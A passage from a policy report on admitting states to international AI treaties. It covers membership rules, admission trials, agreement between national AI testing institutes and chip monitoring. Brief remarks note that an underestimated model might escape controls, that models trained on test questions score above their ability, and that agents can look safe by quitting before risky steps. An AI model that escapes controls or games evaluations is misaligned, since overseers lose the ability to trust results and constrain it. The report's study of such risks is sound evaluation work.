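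It is less clear that any state has a legal right to join. Russia's foreign ministry has published the founding agreement, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). But neither Klerk.ru's summary nor the one from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions a rule on admission, withdrawal or suspension. For now, the case for calling WAICO open depends on officials' statements and on how easily the later signatories got in. Even if officials welcome every government, the organisation could still require a vote to admit new members.

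The date of entry into force is also uncertain. China was the first to approve the agreement, through a decision of its legislature's Standing Committee on 6 November that Beijing Daily (2026) published in full. Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November that Russia's prime minister had then signed a decree accepting it and told the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. On 9 November, Guo still described the organisation as under construction.

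China is the depositary. Depositaries are supposed to be impartial, and under general treaty law they should refer a disputed document to the other states concerned. But China seems very unlikely to accept a document from Taiwan.

Open entry has little downside for WAICO's members because they don't seem to promise much. Klerk.ru describes an organisation that will help countries exchange technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint research and education projects. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's objectives. A member can do all of this without inspectors or a reporting law, so WAICO's growth from 29 to 38 signatories is weak evidence of how open entry would work in a treaty that capped training runs.

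### By invitation

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) calls it the first binding international treaty on AI. Parties promise to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the treaty does not limit how capable a model may be.

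The Council's 46 members can sign and ratify without asking anybody. So can the EU and the eleven outside states that took part in the drafting: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Every other state needs an invitation, and Council of Europe (2025) guidance sets out how to get one:

1. The state's foreign minister, or a diplomat acting on the government's instructions, writes to the Council's Secretary General to request accession. The Committee of Ministers, in which the 46 governments sit, could invite a state on its own initiative, but by custom the state asks first.
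2. The Secretariat consults all the Council's members, including those that aren't parties to the convention, and at the same time any parties from outside the Council.
3. A group of the Committee's rapporteurs on legal cooperation examines the request and passes it to the full Committee.
4. The Committee decides. Article 31 of the convention requires the unanimous consent of the parties as well as a majority in the Committee, which under the Council's statute means two-thirds of the votes cast and more than half of all members.
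5. If the answer is yes, the Secretariat notifies the state, which has five years to use the invitation. It deposits its instrument of accession in Strasbourg, with a representative present or by diplomatic courier. It must attach any reservation at this point, because it can't add one later.
6. The convention binds the state from the first day of the month after three full months have passed. A state that deposits its document on 10 March is bound from 1 July. It must also help to pay for the convention's monitoring.

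Only parties to the treaty can veto an applicant. If Japan ratified, it could block an applicant even though it has no seat on the Committee. A Council member that hadn't ratified could only vote against the applicant. States that ratify early therefore gain control over who joins later. Russia, which the Council expelled in 2022, would need the consent of every party, quite possibly including Ukraine.

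These steps don't include a check that the applicant has suitable laws or anyone competent to apply them. The preamble mentions extending cooperation to other states that share the same values (Council of Europe, 2024), but the procedure doesn't define those values or require proof of them, so each party can judge the applicant however it likes.

No state can use this route yet. Article 31 allows invitations only after the convention has entered into force, which requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council members. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories (twenty states and the EU) on 23 October 2026 and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU isn't a member of the Council, so the convention still needed ratification by four more signatories,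 at least three of them Council members. Even if all four had ratified the next day, the three-month wait would have delayed entry into force until February 2027.

Ten of the convention's 21 signatories signed on the first day, including Britain, the US and the EU. Only eleven more have signed in the two years since. Six of the eleven states outside the Council of Europe that helped draft the text have not signed. Hoxtell wrote in November 2025 that the convention's future value would depend on ratifications from beyond Europe, but no state outside Europe had ratified it by October 2026.

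States that join can take on quite different duties. Article 3 lets each party choose between applying the convention's obligations to private companies and addressing the risks they pose by other means. Norway declared that it would apply the obligations, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", according to Overheid.nl. The EU will rely on its AI Act. Although the drafters set a strict rule on who may join, they gave parties wide latitude over companies, which build nearly all of the most capable models.

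### By a vote of the members

Under Article 4 of the UN Charter, an applicant must be a peace-loving state that accepts the Charter's obligations and, in the organisation's judgement, is "able and willing" to carry them out. The Security Council recommends admission, and the General Assembly then decides by a two-thirds majority. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the recommendation, as the US did with Palestine's application in April 2024, although twelve of the fifteen members voted in favour.

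A legal standard doesn't prevent political bargaining over applicants. In the UN's first years, the Soviet Union blocked several Western-backed states while the Western majority kept out Soviet allies. The International Court of Justice advised in 1948 that a member may not make its consent depend on conditions not listed in Article 4 of the UN Charter, such as the simultaneous admission of other states. But the deadlock ended in 1955 with such a bargain, which admitted sixteen states at once.

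The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a similar standard without a veto. Its 35-member Board recommends an applicant, its General Conference approves the application by majority vote, and both must find the state able and willing to meet its obligations. The leaders of Finland and Norway favour the Agency as the model for their proposed AI body. If that body copied the admission procedure too, a hostile government would need allies to keep out an applicant. The requirement that a state be able to meet its obligations would also give members a reason to ask about an applicant's AI safety institute before voting.

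### By negotiated terms

Article XII of the founding agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) lets a state join "on terms to be agreed". The applicant first submits a long memorandum on its trade laws. Any member can sit on the working party that questions the applicant about the memorandum and asks it to change its laws. Meanwhile, individual members bargain with the applicant over tariffs and access to its service industries, and the best terms any of them obtains apply to all members. The results go into a protocol of accession, which the members approve. The rules require only a two-thirds majority, but in practice members decide by consensus, so any one of them can hold up an applicant.

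Joining the World Trade Organization typically takes ten years or more. The Kyrgyz Republic joined in just under three years, the fastest so far. China took 15 years and accepted special transitional terms, Russia took 19 years, and Kazakhstan took almost 20. Algeria applied in 1987 and had still not joined in August 2024, when Comoros and Timor-Leste became the 165th and 166th members.

Some of the delay comes from poor preparation by applicants, and some from disputes that have little to do with trade law. The US kept Iran's application from reaching a working party for almost nine years. Georgia held up Russia's entry until Switzerland brokered a deal in 2011 on monitoring trade through Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that Georgia claims and Russian forces occupy.

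If India applied to a compute treaty on these terms and the talks took ten years, any compute threshold agreed at the start would be useless by the time it joined. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which amounts to a drop of about 59,000-fold over ten years. An AI treaty could borrow the practice of having a working party question applicants, which is a good way to find gaps in their laws, but it would need to set a deadline for the talks and exclude thresholds from them.

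Instead of blocking an applicant, a WTO member can use Article XIII to let it join but decline to apply the agreement between the two of them. The US did this with Russia for several months in 2012, until Congress changed a Cold War trade law. This option suits duties that one state owes to another, such as approving chip sales or sharing test results. It wouldn't work for a cap on training, because a state that exempted itself from the cap towards one rival would in effect be exempt towards everyone.

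### What fifteen AI instruments have in common

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared how fifteen international AI bodies, agreements and declarations define who belongs. They picked prominent examples from Western-led bodies, UN bodies, regional strategies from developing countries, and initiatives led by China. For each one, they recorded the entry rule from public documents and scored its breadth from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal). They also scored how much of an organisation's formal structure existed, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

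They then scored the emphasis that each text puts on various principles at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these scores into one measure of orientation:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means that a text leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative one that it leans towards rights and safety. Sorted by entry rule, the results are:

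| Entry rule | Instruments | Orientation scores |
|---|---|---|
| Open to all states | WAICO; China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative; UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation; UN dialogue and scientific panel | +2.0; +1.5; +1.0; 0.0 |
| Shared values | Global Partnership on AI; network of AI safety institutes; G7 Hiroshima Process; Council of Europe convention | −1.0; −1.0; −1.5; −1.5 |
| Regional | African Union strategy; ASEAN guide; EU AI Act | +1.5; 0.0; −2.0 |
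| Club | BRICS statement; Seoul declaration; Bletchley declaration | +2.0; −0.5; −1.0 |
| Capability | OECD principles | −1.0 |

Their main finding is that no established multilateral body in the sample combines the three features of WAICO's proposed design: open membership, no test of values or type of government, and an agenda centred on development. Only China's own 2023 initiative comes close, but it is a declaration, which WAICO is meant to turn into an organisation. They expect critics to object that they left out the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with universal membership that works to close the digital divide. They answer that it is a technical agency within the UN system and doesn't make general rules for AI.

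The gap Guey and colleagues describe seems real, but their scoring makes it look wider. Three principles add to the orientation score and only two subtract from it, so a text that fully emphasised all five would score +1, the same as UNESCO's. They also claim that the bodies that screen members by values are the same ones that lean towards rights and safety. Their table only partly supports this. All four bodies with a values test have negative scores, but so do four without one: the EU AI Act, the OECD principles and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

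The entry codes are rough as well. A state can't apply to join the EU AI Act, which is a law, or accede to the Bletchley declaration, which isn't binding. The Council of Europe convention is coded as "values-gated" because of its stated purpose, but its accession clause has no test of values and gives each party a veto, which would matter more to an applicant than the stated purpose.

Guey and colleagues wrote their draft in June 2026, before any state had signed the WAICO agreement, so they coded a plan and compared it with finished legal texts, a mismatch they acknowledge. WAICO scored one out of five for machinery, the joint lowest in the sample, but that score is out of date now that the organisation has a founding agreement and a list of signatories. They also read WAICO as the start of a second pole in AI governance, organised around sovereignty and development. But governments don't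 seem to feel they must choose between the poles. Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention on the day it opened for signature and the WAICO agreement less than two years later.

### Shared values or universal entry

One argument for a values test is that no treaty can fully define terms like "unacceptable risk" or "appropriate measures", and governments with similar political commitments are more likely to interpret them the same way. They may also trust one another with sensitive test results. In countries with independent courts and newspapers, an engineer who knows of a secret training run has somewhere to report it, so other members don't depend entirely on what the government tells them. According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted the Council of Europe convention to be an agreement among like-minded democracies on how states should and shouldn't use AI, and the treaty could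 also serve as a tool in the contest with China.

In those negotiations, like-minded governments weakened the treaty themselves, since China took no part. The US, with support from Canada, Japan and Britain, pressed for flexible rules, especially on private companies. Many EU governments also put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text, since the AI Act would bind them anyway. Campaign groups such as Access Now warned that the treaty could end up as a declaration of principles with little binding force. Hoxtell concludes that the resulting exemptions for companies and national security will probably make the convention less effective.

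Governments also change after they join, and a test of values at entry would miss this. The Biden administration signed the convention in 2024, but its successor opposes global regulation of AI.

Supporters of universal entry argue that everybody should help make the rules for a technology that affects everybody. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. A country that an organisation rejects for its politics also has no reason to follow that organisation's rules, and is free to join a rival. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* observed that China presents itself as speaking for developing countries left behind in the AI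 race.

The most serious objection to broad membership is that it tends to weaken a treaty's commitments. Guey and colleagues accept that WAICO's design trades strong commitments for broad membership. An open invitation also doesn't guarantee that the necessary states will join, as the G7's absence from WAICO shows. But the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties and no political test for joining, and its inspectors can enter chemical plants. Its negotiators fixed the obligations before they opened the treaty for signature, so states that joined later couldn't negotiate weaker ones. Whether broad membership weakens commitments may therefore depend less on who can join than on whether new members can change the obligations.

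Whether a treaty should admit only governments that share certain political values depends on what the treaty is for. A convention on how governments may use AI on their own citizens loses much of its purpose if it admits governments that reject the rights it protects. A cap on training compute has to cover China, whatever the other parties think of its political system. They need to know whether China can and will stop a prohibited training run. The US and the Soviet Union shared almost no political values in 1987, when they agreed to let each other's inspectors into their missile bases.

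## Testing a state before it is admitted

A conformance trial tests, before or during admission, whether a state can do what the treaty requires. It can show that a government is able to stop a prohibited training run, but it is harder to test whether the government will want to when the run belongs to its own leading company. No published AI treaty proposal sets out a full trial, though the certification scheme from Trager and colleagues comes closest.

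### What a trial would examine

The duties in those proposals suggest five requirements: laws in force on large training runs, a regulator with the power to stop a run, a declared inventory of chips, an institute that can test models, and access for foreign inspectors. Assessors could check each one on paper or in practice. The tests below are illustrations, since no treaty or proposal prescribes them.

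| Requirement | Test on paper | Test of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Laws in force | Lawyers read the statute and its penalties | The regulator issues a real order under the law to a cooperating company, which has to obey |
| Power to stop a run | Legal mandate, budget and staff list | Assessors choose a training run without notice and time how long the regulator takes to halt it |
| Chip inventory | A register of sites and chips | Assessors count chips in rooms they pick at random, and trace a sample of imported chips to their present location |
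| Ability to test models | Published methods and staff qualifications | The institute examines a model whose dangerous abilities the assessors already know |
| Access for inspectors | Law on entry to private premises | Inspectors arrive at a site of their choice and record how long they wait at the gate |

The practical tests cost more, but some are still cheap. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a run halted for an hour can resume from the last copy. If ten thousand chips rent for $2 an hour each, the halt wastes about $20,000, which a treaty organisation could reimburse.

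The chip inventory is harder to check. Counting chips at declared sites can show that the register is correct, but not that it is complete. To check completeness, assessors need a source the applicant did not write, such as the manufacturers' sales records, and then have to trace individual chips to their current locations. Older regimes have had much more trouble with completeness than with correctness.

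A strict requirement on testing models would exclude most countries. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI policy site, eleven jurisdictions have AI safety institutes or similar bodies that test foundation models. Even a strong institute may lack the legal power to require tests. The American institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 keeps testing voluntary. The United States could therefore easily pass the technical part of a trial but fail the legal part.

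A small team can run paper tests on many countries at once. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using information public by the end of August 2026. The report comes from a China-based organisation, and one of its two leads is a Cambridge researcher. Most countries did fairly well on institutions and worse on evaluation, verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report warns against reading the results as a ranking.

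A desk review of this kind would be a sensible first stage, because an applicant that lacks a required law could pass it before anyone pays for travel. But the review can't show whether a regulator uses its powers, and it underrates governments that do competent work but publish little about it.

### Three precedents, all of them after entry

The best working models are the inspection systems for aviation, chemical weapons and nuclear safeguards. All three examine states that have already joined, so they offer no example of a state failing and being kept out. An applicant to an AI treaty would not yet have accepted any duty to admit inspectors, so the assessors would need a separate agreement with it.

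| | Aviation safety audit | Chemical weapons declaration | Nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state supplies | Answers to several hundred standard questions, with evidence | A list of weapons, production sites and relevant chemical plants | An inventory of nuclear material, then wider information on sites, research and trade |
| Assessor | Staff of the UN aviation agency and experts on loan from other states | International inspectors | International inspectors and analysts |
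| Duration | Roughly two weeks on site, and months overall | 30 days to declare; inspections follow over weeks or years | Often several years |
| Result | A published percentage | A confirmed or disputed declaration, without a score | A yearly conclusion about the whole state |

### Aviation safety audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999. Its auditors examine the national regulator and visit airlines and airports mainly to see whether the regulator really supervises them. Each state signs a memorandum on how the audits will run. ICAO divides oversight into eight critical elements:

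1. Primary aviation legislation
2. Specific operating regulations
3. A state system with defined functions
4. Qualified technical staff
5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information
6. Licensing, certification and approval
7. Surveillance of those who hold licences
8. Resolution of safety problems

The first five items on the list concern what a state has set up, and auditors can check much of that from documents. For the last three, auditors need evidence that the regulator is doing its work, such as inspection files and a record of what it did after finding a fault. An AI treaty could use this list almost unchanged, replacing airlines and airports with training runs and data centres.

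The state first answers the questions itself and uploads its evidence. The auditors then interview officials, sample files and mark each answer as satisfactory or not. The score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is a simple percentage:

score = 100 × satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions

A state with 560 satisfactory answers out of 700 scores 80% and must then submit a plan for correcting the rest. If the auditors find something that puts flights at immediate risk, ICAO raises a "significant safety concern" and publishes it unless the state fixes the problem quickly. ICAO published one about Thailand's certification of airlines in June 2015 and lifted it in October 2017, after Thailand had recertified its international carriers. The US also rates foreign aviation regulators by its own method.

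A single percentage can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 500 of the 700 questions cover laws, staff and guidance, and the other 200 cover actual supervision. A state that answers the first 500 well but does only half of what the other 200 cover would score 86%. The treaty would therefore need a minimum score for each element as well as overall.

A high audit score does not guarantee good oversight. The United States has long scored well above the world average, yet its regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the safety assessment to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators would be similarly tempted to delegate, because the developers employ most of the people who understand the models. Scores also go out of date. ICAO moved from periodic audits to continuous monitoring in 2013, but a state can still go many years without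 a full visit.

### Initial declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Within 30 days of becoming a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must declare its chemical weapons, the places where it made them and its relevant chemical industry. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then compare the declaration with what they find. At a storage site they count munitions, take samples and attach seals. These checks are meant to set a baseline for tracking each weapon until it is destroyed, so the state doesn't receive a grade.

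Many of the first parties missed the 30-day deadline, often because no ministry had the information or the legal power to collect it from companies. An AI treaty that required a chip register before admission would avoid much of this delay, since a state could not join until it had collected the information.

False declarations are a worse problem. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international mission had removed from the country by June 2014. The OPCW doubted that the list was complete and sent a team to question Syrian officials. By late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. OPCW investigators also concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in March 2017, nearly three years after the last declared chemicals were removed. In Libya, the government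 that replaced Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 found chemical shells that his government had left out of its 2004 declaration.

The inspections in Syria were useful, since the chemicals they covered left the country. The declaration also gave investigators specific written claims to test against samples and documents, but it could not show that nothing was missing. The Convention's remedy is a challenge inspection, which a party can request at any site on short notice, but no party ever has. Governments seem reluctant to make an accusation that might turn out wrong or invite one in return. If an AI treaty relied on individual members to request surprise visits, they would probably be just as reluctant, so it would be safer to have the assessors carry out a fixed number routinely.

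### The International Atomic Energy Agency's broader conclusion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has gone further than the OPCW in trying to establish that a state's declaration is complete. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It then submits an inventory of its nuclear material, which inspectors verify.

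This initial check can work well. North Korea submitted its inventory in 1992, and the Agency's analysis of samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. But North Korea had joined the treaty in 1985 and taken more than six years to bring its safeguards agreement into force, although the treaty allows eighteen months. Throughout that time it was a party, but inspectors had access to only a small part of its main nuclear site. An entry trial would remove this gap, because a state would have to negotiate its inspections before becoming a member.

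Iraq exposed a different weakness. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited to check declared material. In response, the Agency's members agreed in 1997 on a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it reports on its nuclear research, manufacturing and trade as well as its material, and lets inspectors visit other locations, usually with 24 hours' notice.

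Once both agreements are in force, the Agency evaluates the state as a whole, combining inspection results with satellite images, trade data and environmental samples. If it finds no sign of missing declared material or of undeclared material or activities, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It must reach this conclusion again each year. For 2023 it did so for 74 of the 136 states that had both agreements in force. Japan and Canada each waited between four and five years for their first one, despite cooperating fully. The Agency can carry out fewer routine inspections in a state that has the conclusion, which gives governments a practical reason to seek it.

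The conclusion still rests on an absence of evidence, so it is only as reliable as the search. Nuclear inspectors can find traces of past work more easily than AI inspectors could, because a cloth wiped across a surface can pick up uranium particles years after enrichment. A finished training run leaves only logs, which its owner can delete, and the model itself, which fits on a few hard drives.

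An AI treaty could hardly make every applicant wait four or five years, because its compute thresholds would go out of date in that time. It could test for correctness, which takes weeks, before admitting a state, and judge completeness once the state has been a member for some time.

### How far AI testers agree with each other

In one part of the trial, a state's institute would test a model and compare its result with a reference. This is fair only if competent testers get roughly the same result. There is now some evidence on whether they do, mostly from a group of government testing bodies that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and it has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the US.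 The network has published three joint exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, which were meant to improve methods, not to test the members.

Small choices in how a test is run can easily change its result. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AISI, 2024) reports that the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same school mathematics problems. Singapore first got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the US 96.4%. After sharing their code and logs, the teams traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how the software extracted the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

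Each team wrote its own instructions for the model on a reading test, and the model scored 73.3 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the US. If a trial had required results within five points of the American ones, Singapore would have failed on both tests and Britain on one, although nobody doubts that both have competent institutes. It might be better to grade an applicant on whether it can find out why its result differs.

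#### The Singaporean and Korean comparison

The 2024 benchmarks were easy and are now obsolete. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer comparison using AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and databases. The Singaporean and Korean institutes tested the same three agents on the same twelve office tasks. In one task, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company without passing on internal notes about possibly suing it. The two institutes agreed on the scoring criteria and used the same AI model as judge, but each built its own testing software.

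On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one agent was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of Korea's. It handled sensitive data almost perfectly in both sets of runs, so the gap came from how often it completed the task correctly. For the other two agents, the institutes' results were within four points of each other. Each figure comes from only six tasks, run ten times each, so a single task that always failed for a technical reason would lower the score by almost 17 points.

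Baek and colleagues also dealt with agents that look safe only because they give up before reaching the step at which they could leak anything. In Korea's runs of the Singaporean tasks, 12.8% of the safety criteria for one agent never came into play, compared with 2.1% in Singapore's. The two institutes left these criteria out of the safety score and reported them separately. Assessors of states would meet the same problem with a regulator that has a clean record only because its territory has never had a large training run, and they should mark it as untested.

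#### Judges and broken test environments

People can't read every transcript from a large test, so institutes often have another AI model grade them. In the July 2025 exercise, human annotators checked two such judges in nine languages. NAAIMES's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) reports that one judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the averages as about 23% and 28%. The judges were usually too lenient, and they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

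An AI judge can give consistent verdicts that differ from those of other methods. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared an AI judge with a benchmark's own automatic scoring on 2,160 task attempts. The two methods gave the same verdict 56.2% of the time, although the judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded an attempt twice. Repeating a test with the same judge would therefore do little to show whether its verdicts are right.

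Another part of the July 2025 exercise measured hacking ability. In 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, they ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files. UK AISI notes that the tasks were still solvable but that the faults may have led testers to underestimate the agents. Underestimating a model would be dangerous in a treaty, because a model that seems unable to hack might escape controls. The published accounts also disagree about which model got worse as testers increased the randomness of its answers. In the full report, Model E got worse and Model F was unaffected, while the British summary reverses the two. This is probably a labelling error, but a treaty body would want a procedure for catching such errors before anyone acted on a result.

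#### Taking part and being able to test

Membership of the network doesn't prove that a state can test models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published records of the three exercises to check what each institute had done. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Australia ran its own tests in the two later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU did so in the third. Adan and colleagues found no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model.

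Kenya contributed a good deal in other ways. Its staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated material into Kiswahili and helped to analyse the hacking results. Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks with its own scoring tools. The records can't show whether Kenya or Canada was unable to run the tests or simply didn't need to, since dividing up the work is a reasonable way to run a joint project. An admission trial would have to settle this by having the institute carry out a whole evaluation with its own staff and computers.

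Adan and colleagues also argue that independent evaluators need the ability to run and repeat tests, the freedom to choose their methods and publish their findings, and enough lasting support to continue. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but public records show no dedicated computing power. During a trial, a state could be asked for a budget and a contract for computing time as well as a test result, because it might otherwise pass with borrowed chips and have none a year later.

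The institutes have begun to write down common methods. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which reports on a meeting in late 2025, records agreement that evaluations should have clear objectives, report their uncertainty and be repeatable by others. The network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July 2026. It advises testers to keep scoring rules identical between models, but to vary the instructions where necessary to bring out a model's best performance. It does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or how to interpret results, which are the parts a treaty would need most. Agents are next on the network's agenda, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

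At present, a trial could fairly require an institute to run a fixed test, document every setting and explain any difference from the reference result, but it could not yet fairly fail an institute just because its score for an AI agent was somewhat different.

### Which chip-monitoring methods are ready

A trial can only examine monitoring methods that exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty methods of monitoring, verifying and enforcing limits on computing. The methods a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. The ratings for five monitoring methods vary widely.

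| Method | Readiness, as Ansari rates it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable now | Misses privately owned chips and work split between companies |
| Software that recognises AI training | Deployable with cooperative companies | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection | Can't tell AI training from other heavy computing |
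| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near term | Customers can spread orders over several companies or countries |
| Tamper-resistant counters inside chips | Needs research | No working prototypes |

An applicant could demonstrate the first three today. Assessors might rent chips under several names and see whether the regulator connects the orders. They might also ask it to pick out the training runs in a month of anonymised usage records.

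The recognition software has reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but most of its alarms could still be false. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs, 100 of them AI training, and the software is wrong 5% of the time about both training runs and other jobs. It would flag 95 of the training runs and 495 other jobs, so more than four-fifths of its alarms would be false. Inspectors could use it to decide where to look first, but not as proof.

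A regulator that relied on electricity meters would see the largest data centres but could easily miss smaller training runs. Ansari cites the language model BLOOM, which consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, low enough to hide in an ordinary industrial building. Yet by the usual rule of thumb, training BLOOM took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, forty times the level at which Scher and colleagues would require a report.

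Counters inside the chips would solve many of these problems because they would record operations wherever the chips were. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but they were designed for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's own software. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. A treaty that opened in 2027 could not reasonably require such counters for entry before the early 2030s.

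The likely founding members are not ahead of other states in verifying compute use. Ansari points out that rules in the EU, the US and Britain have relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none of the three has an independent technical way to check them. The founding members would have to pass their own test before they could credibly set one for other states.

### An illustration with twenty planted violations

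Suppose assessors arrange 20 violations with the help of cooperating companies. Some are racks of undeclared chips, and others are training runs that their owners report as smaller than they are. The national authority knows the trial is under way but not where the violations are, and it must find at least 18 of them.

If the authority has the same chance p of finding each violation, and finding one doesn't affect its chance of finding another, the probability of passing follows the binomial formula:

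P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), summed over k = 18, 19 and 20

Here k is the number of violations found, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k violations out of twenty. For an authority that finds 95% of violations on average, the three terms are 0.189, 0.377 and 0.358, so it passes about 92% of the time. For one that finds 70%, the terms are 0.028, 0.007 and 0.001, so it passes about 3.5% of the time. If the weaker authority gets three independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.035)^3, or about 10%.

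| Violations the authority finds on average | Passes in one attempt | Passes at least once in three |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 68% | 97% |
| 80% | 21% | 50% |
| 70% | 3.5% | 10% |

The trial separates good authorities from bad ones quite well, but it is less reliable for those in between. An authority that misses a fifth of all violations has an even chance of getting its state admitted if it can try three times. Retakes help weak applicants more than strong ones, although they seem fair because a good authority fails one time in thirteen through bad luck.

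A longer trial would reduce the problem. With 40 planted violations and a pass mark of 36, the authority that finds 95% of violations would pass 95% of the time, and the one that finds 70% would pass about 0.3% of the time, or under 1% if allowed three attempts. But a trial of this length requires arranging twice as many violations, each with a company willing to take part and keep quiet.

The formula also assumes that violations are independent, and real ones often aren't. An authority with no access to the records of foreign cloud companies will miss every violation that uses rented chips abroad, so its score depends mainly on how many of those the assessors happened to include. Counting violations also gives a small unreported cluster the same weight as an enormous secret training run, so the rules might require the authority to find all of the largest violations. The assessors would also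 have to watch for false alarms, because an authority could find all twenty violations by accusing every company in the country.

### When states prepare only for the test

A state that knows which violations a trial will contain can prepare for only those. Suppose an authority must find at least 18 of 20 planted violations to pass. It has trained its staff on the published kinds until they find 95% of them, but they find only 40% of violations of kinds they have not seen before. The authority would pass 92% of the time if the assessors planted only published kinds, but less than 1% of the time if half of the violations were of new kinds.

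Car makers have exploited a predictable test on a large scale. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. AI evaluation has a similar problem, because a model trained on the test questions may score higher than its abilities justify. NAAIMES therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private.

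Secrecy would make it harder for honest applicants to prepare, though. ICAO lets states see its audit questions in advance, and a poor country with a new regulator can use them as a list of what to build. Governments would also find it hard to accept rejection over questions they were never allowed to see, especially if rivals had written them. The treaty could list the kinds of ability to be tested and keep the particular violations secret. After each trial, the assessors could disclose the violations they had planted so that the applicant could contest the result, but they would then need a new set for every retake.

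A government could also strengthen its staff temporarily, by hiring foreign consultants for the month of the trial or moving its best engineers from other ministries. Assessors could counter this by announcing a year-long window and choosing the week themselves. They could also return after admission, when the state no longer has a reason to impress them but is obliged to let them in. The treaty could withhold some of the state's rights until it passes one of these later visits.

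## Conditional membership

Conditional members have joined a treaty but still have to earn some of its rights. None of the published AI proposals includes such a status. Scher and colleagues propose a staged rollout, but it phases in the treaty for all members together. Several existing treaties and organisations do have conditional membership, although their rules for it differ on nearly every detail.

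### What the status grants and withholds

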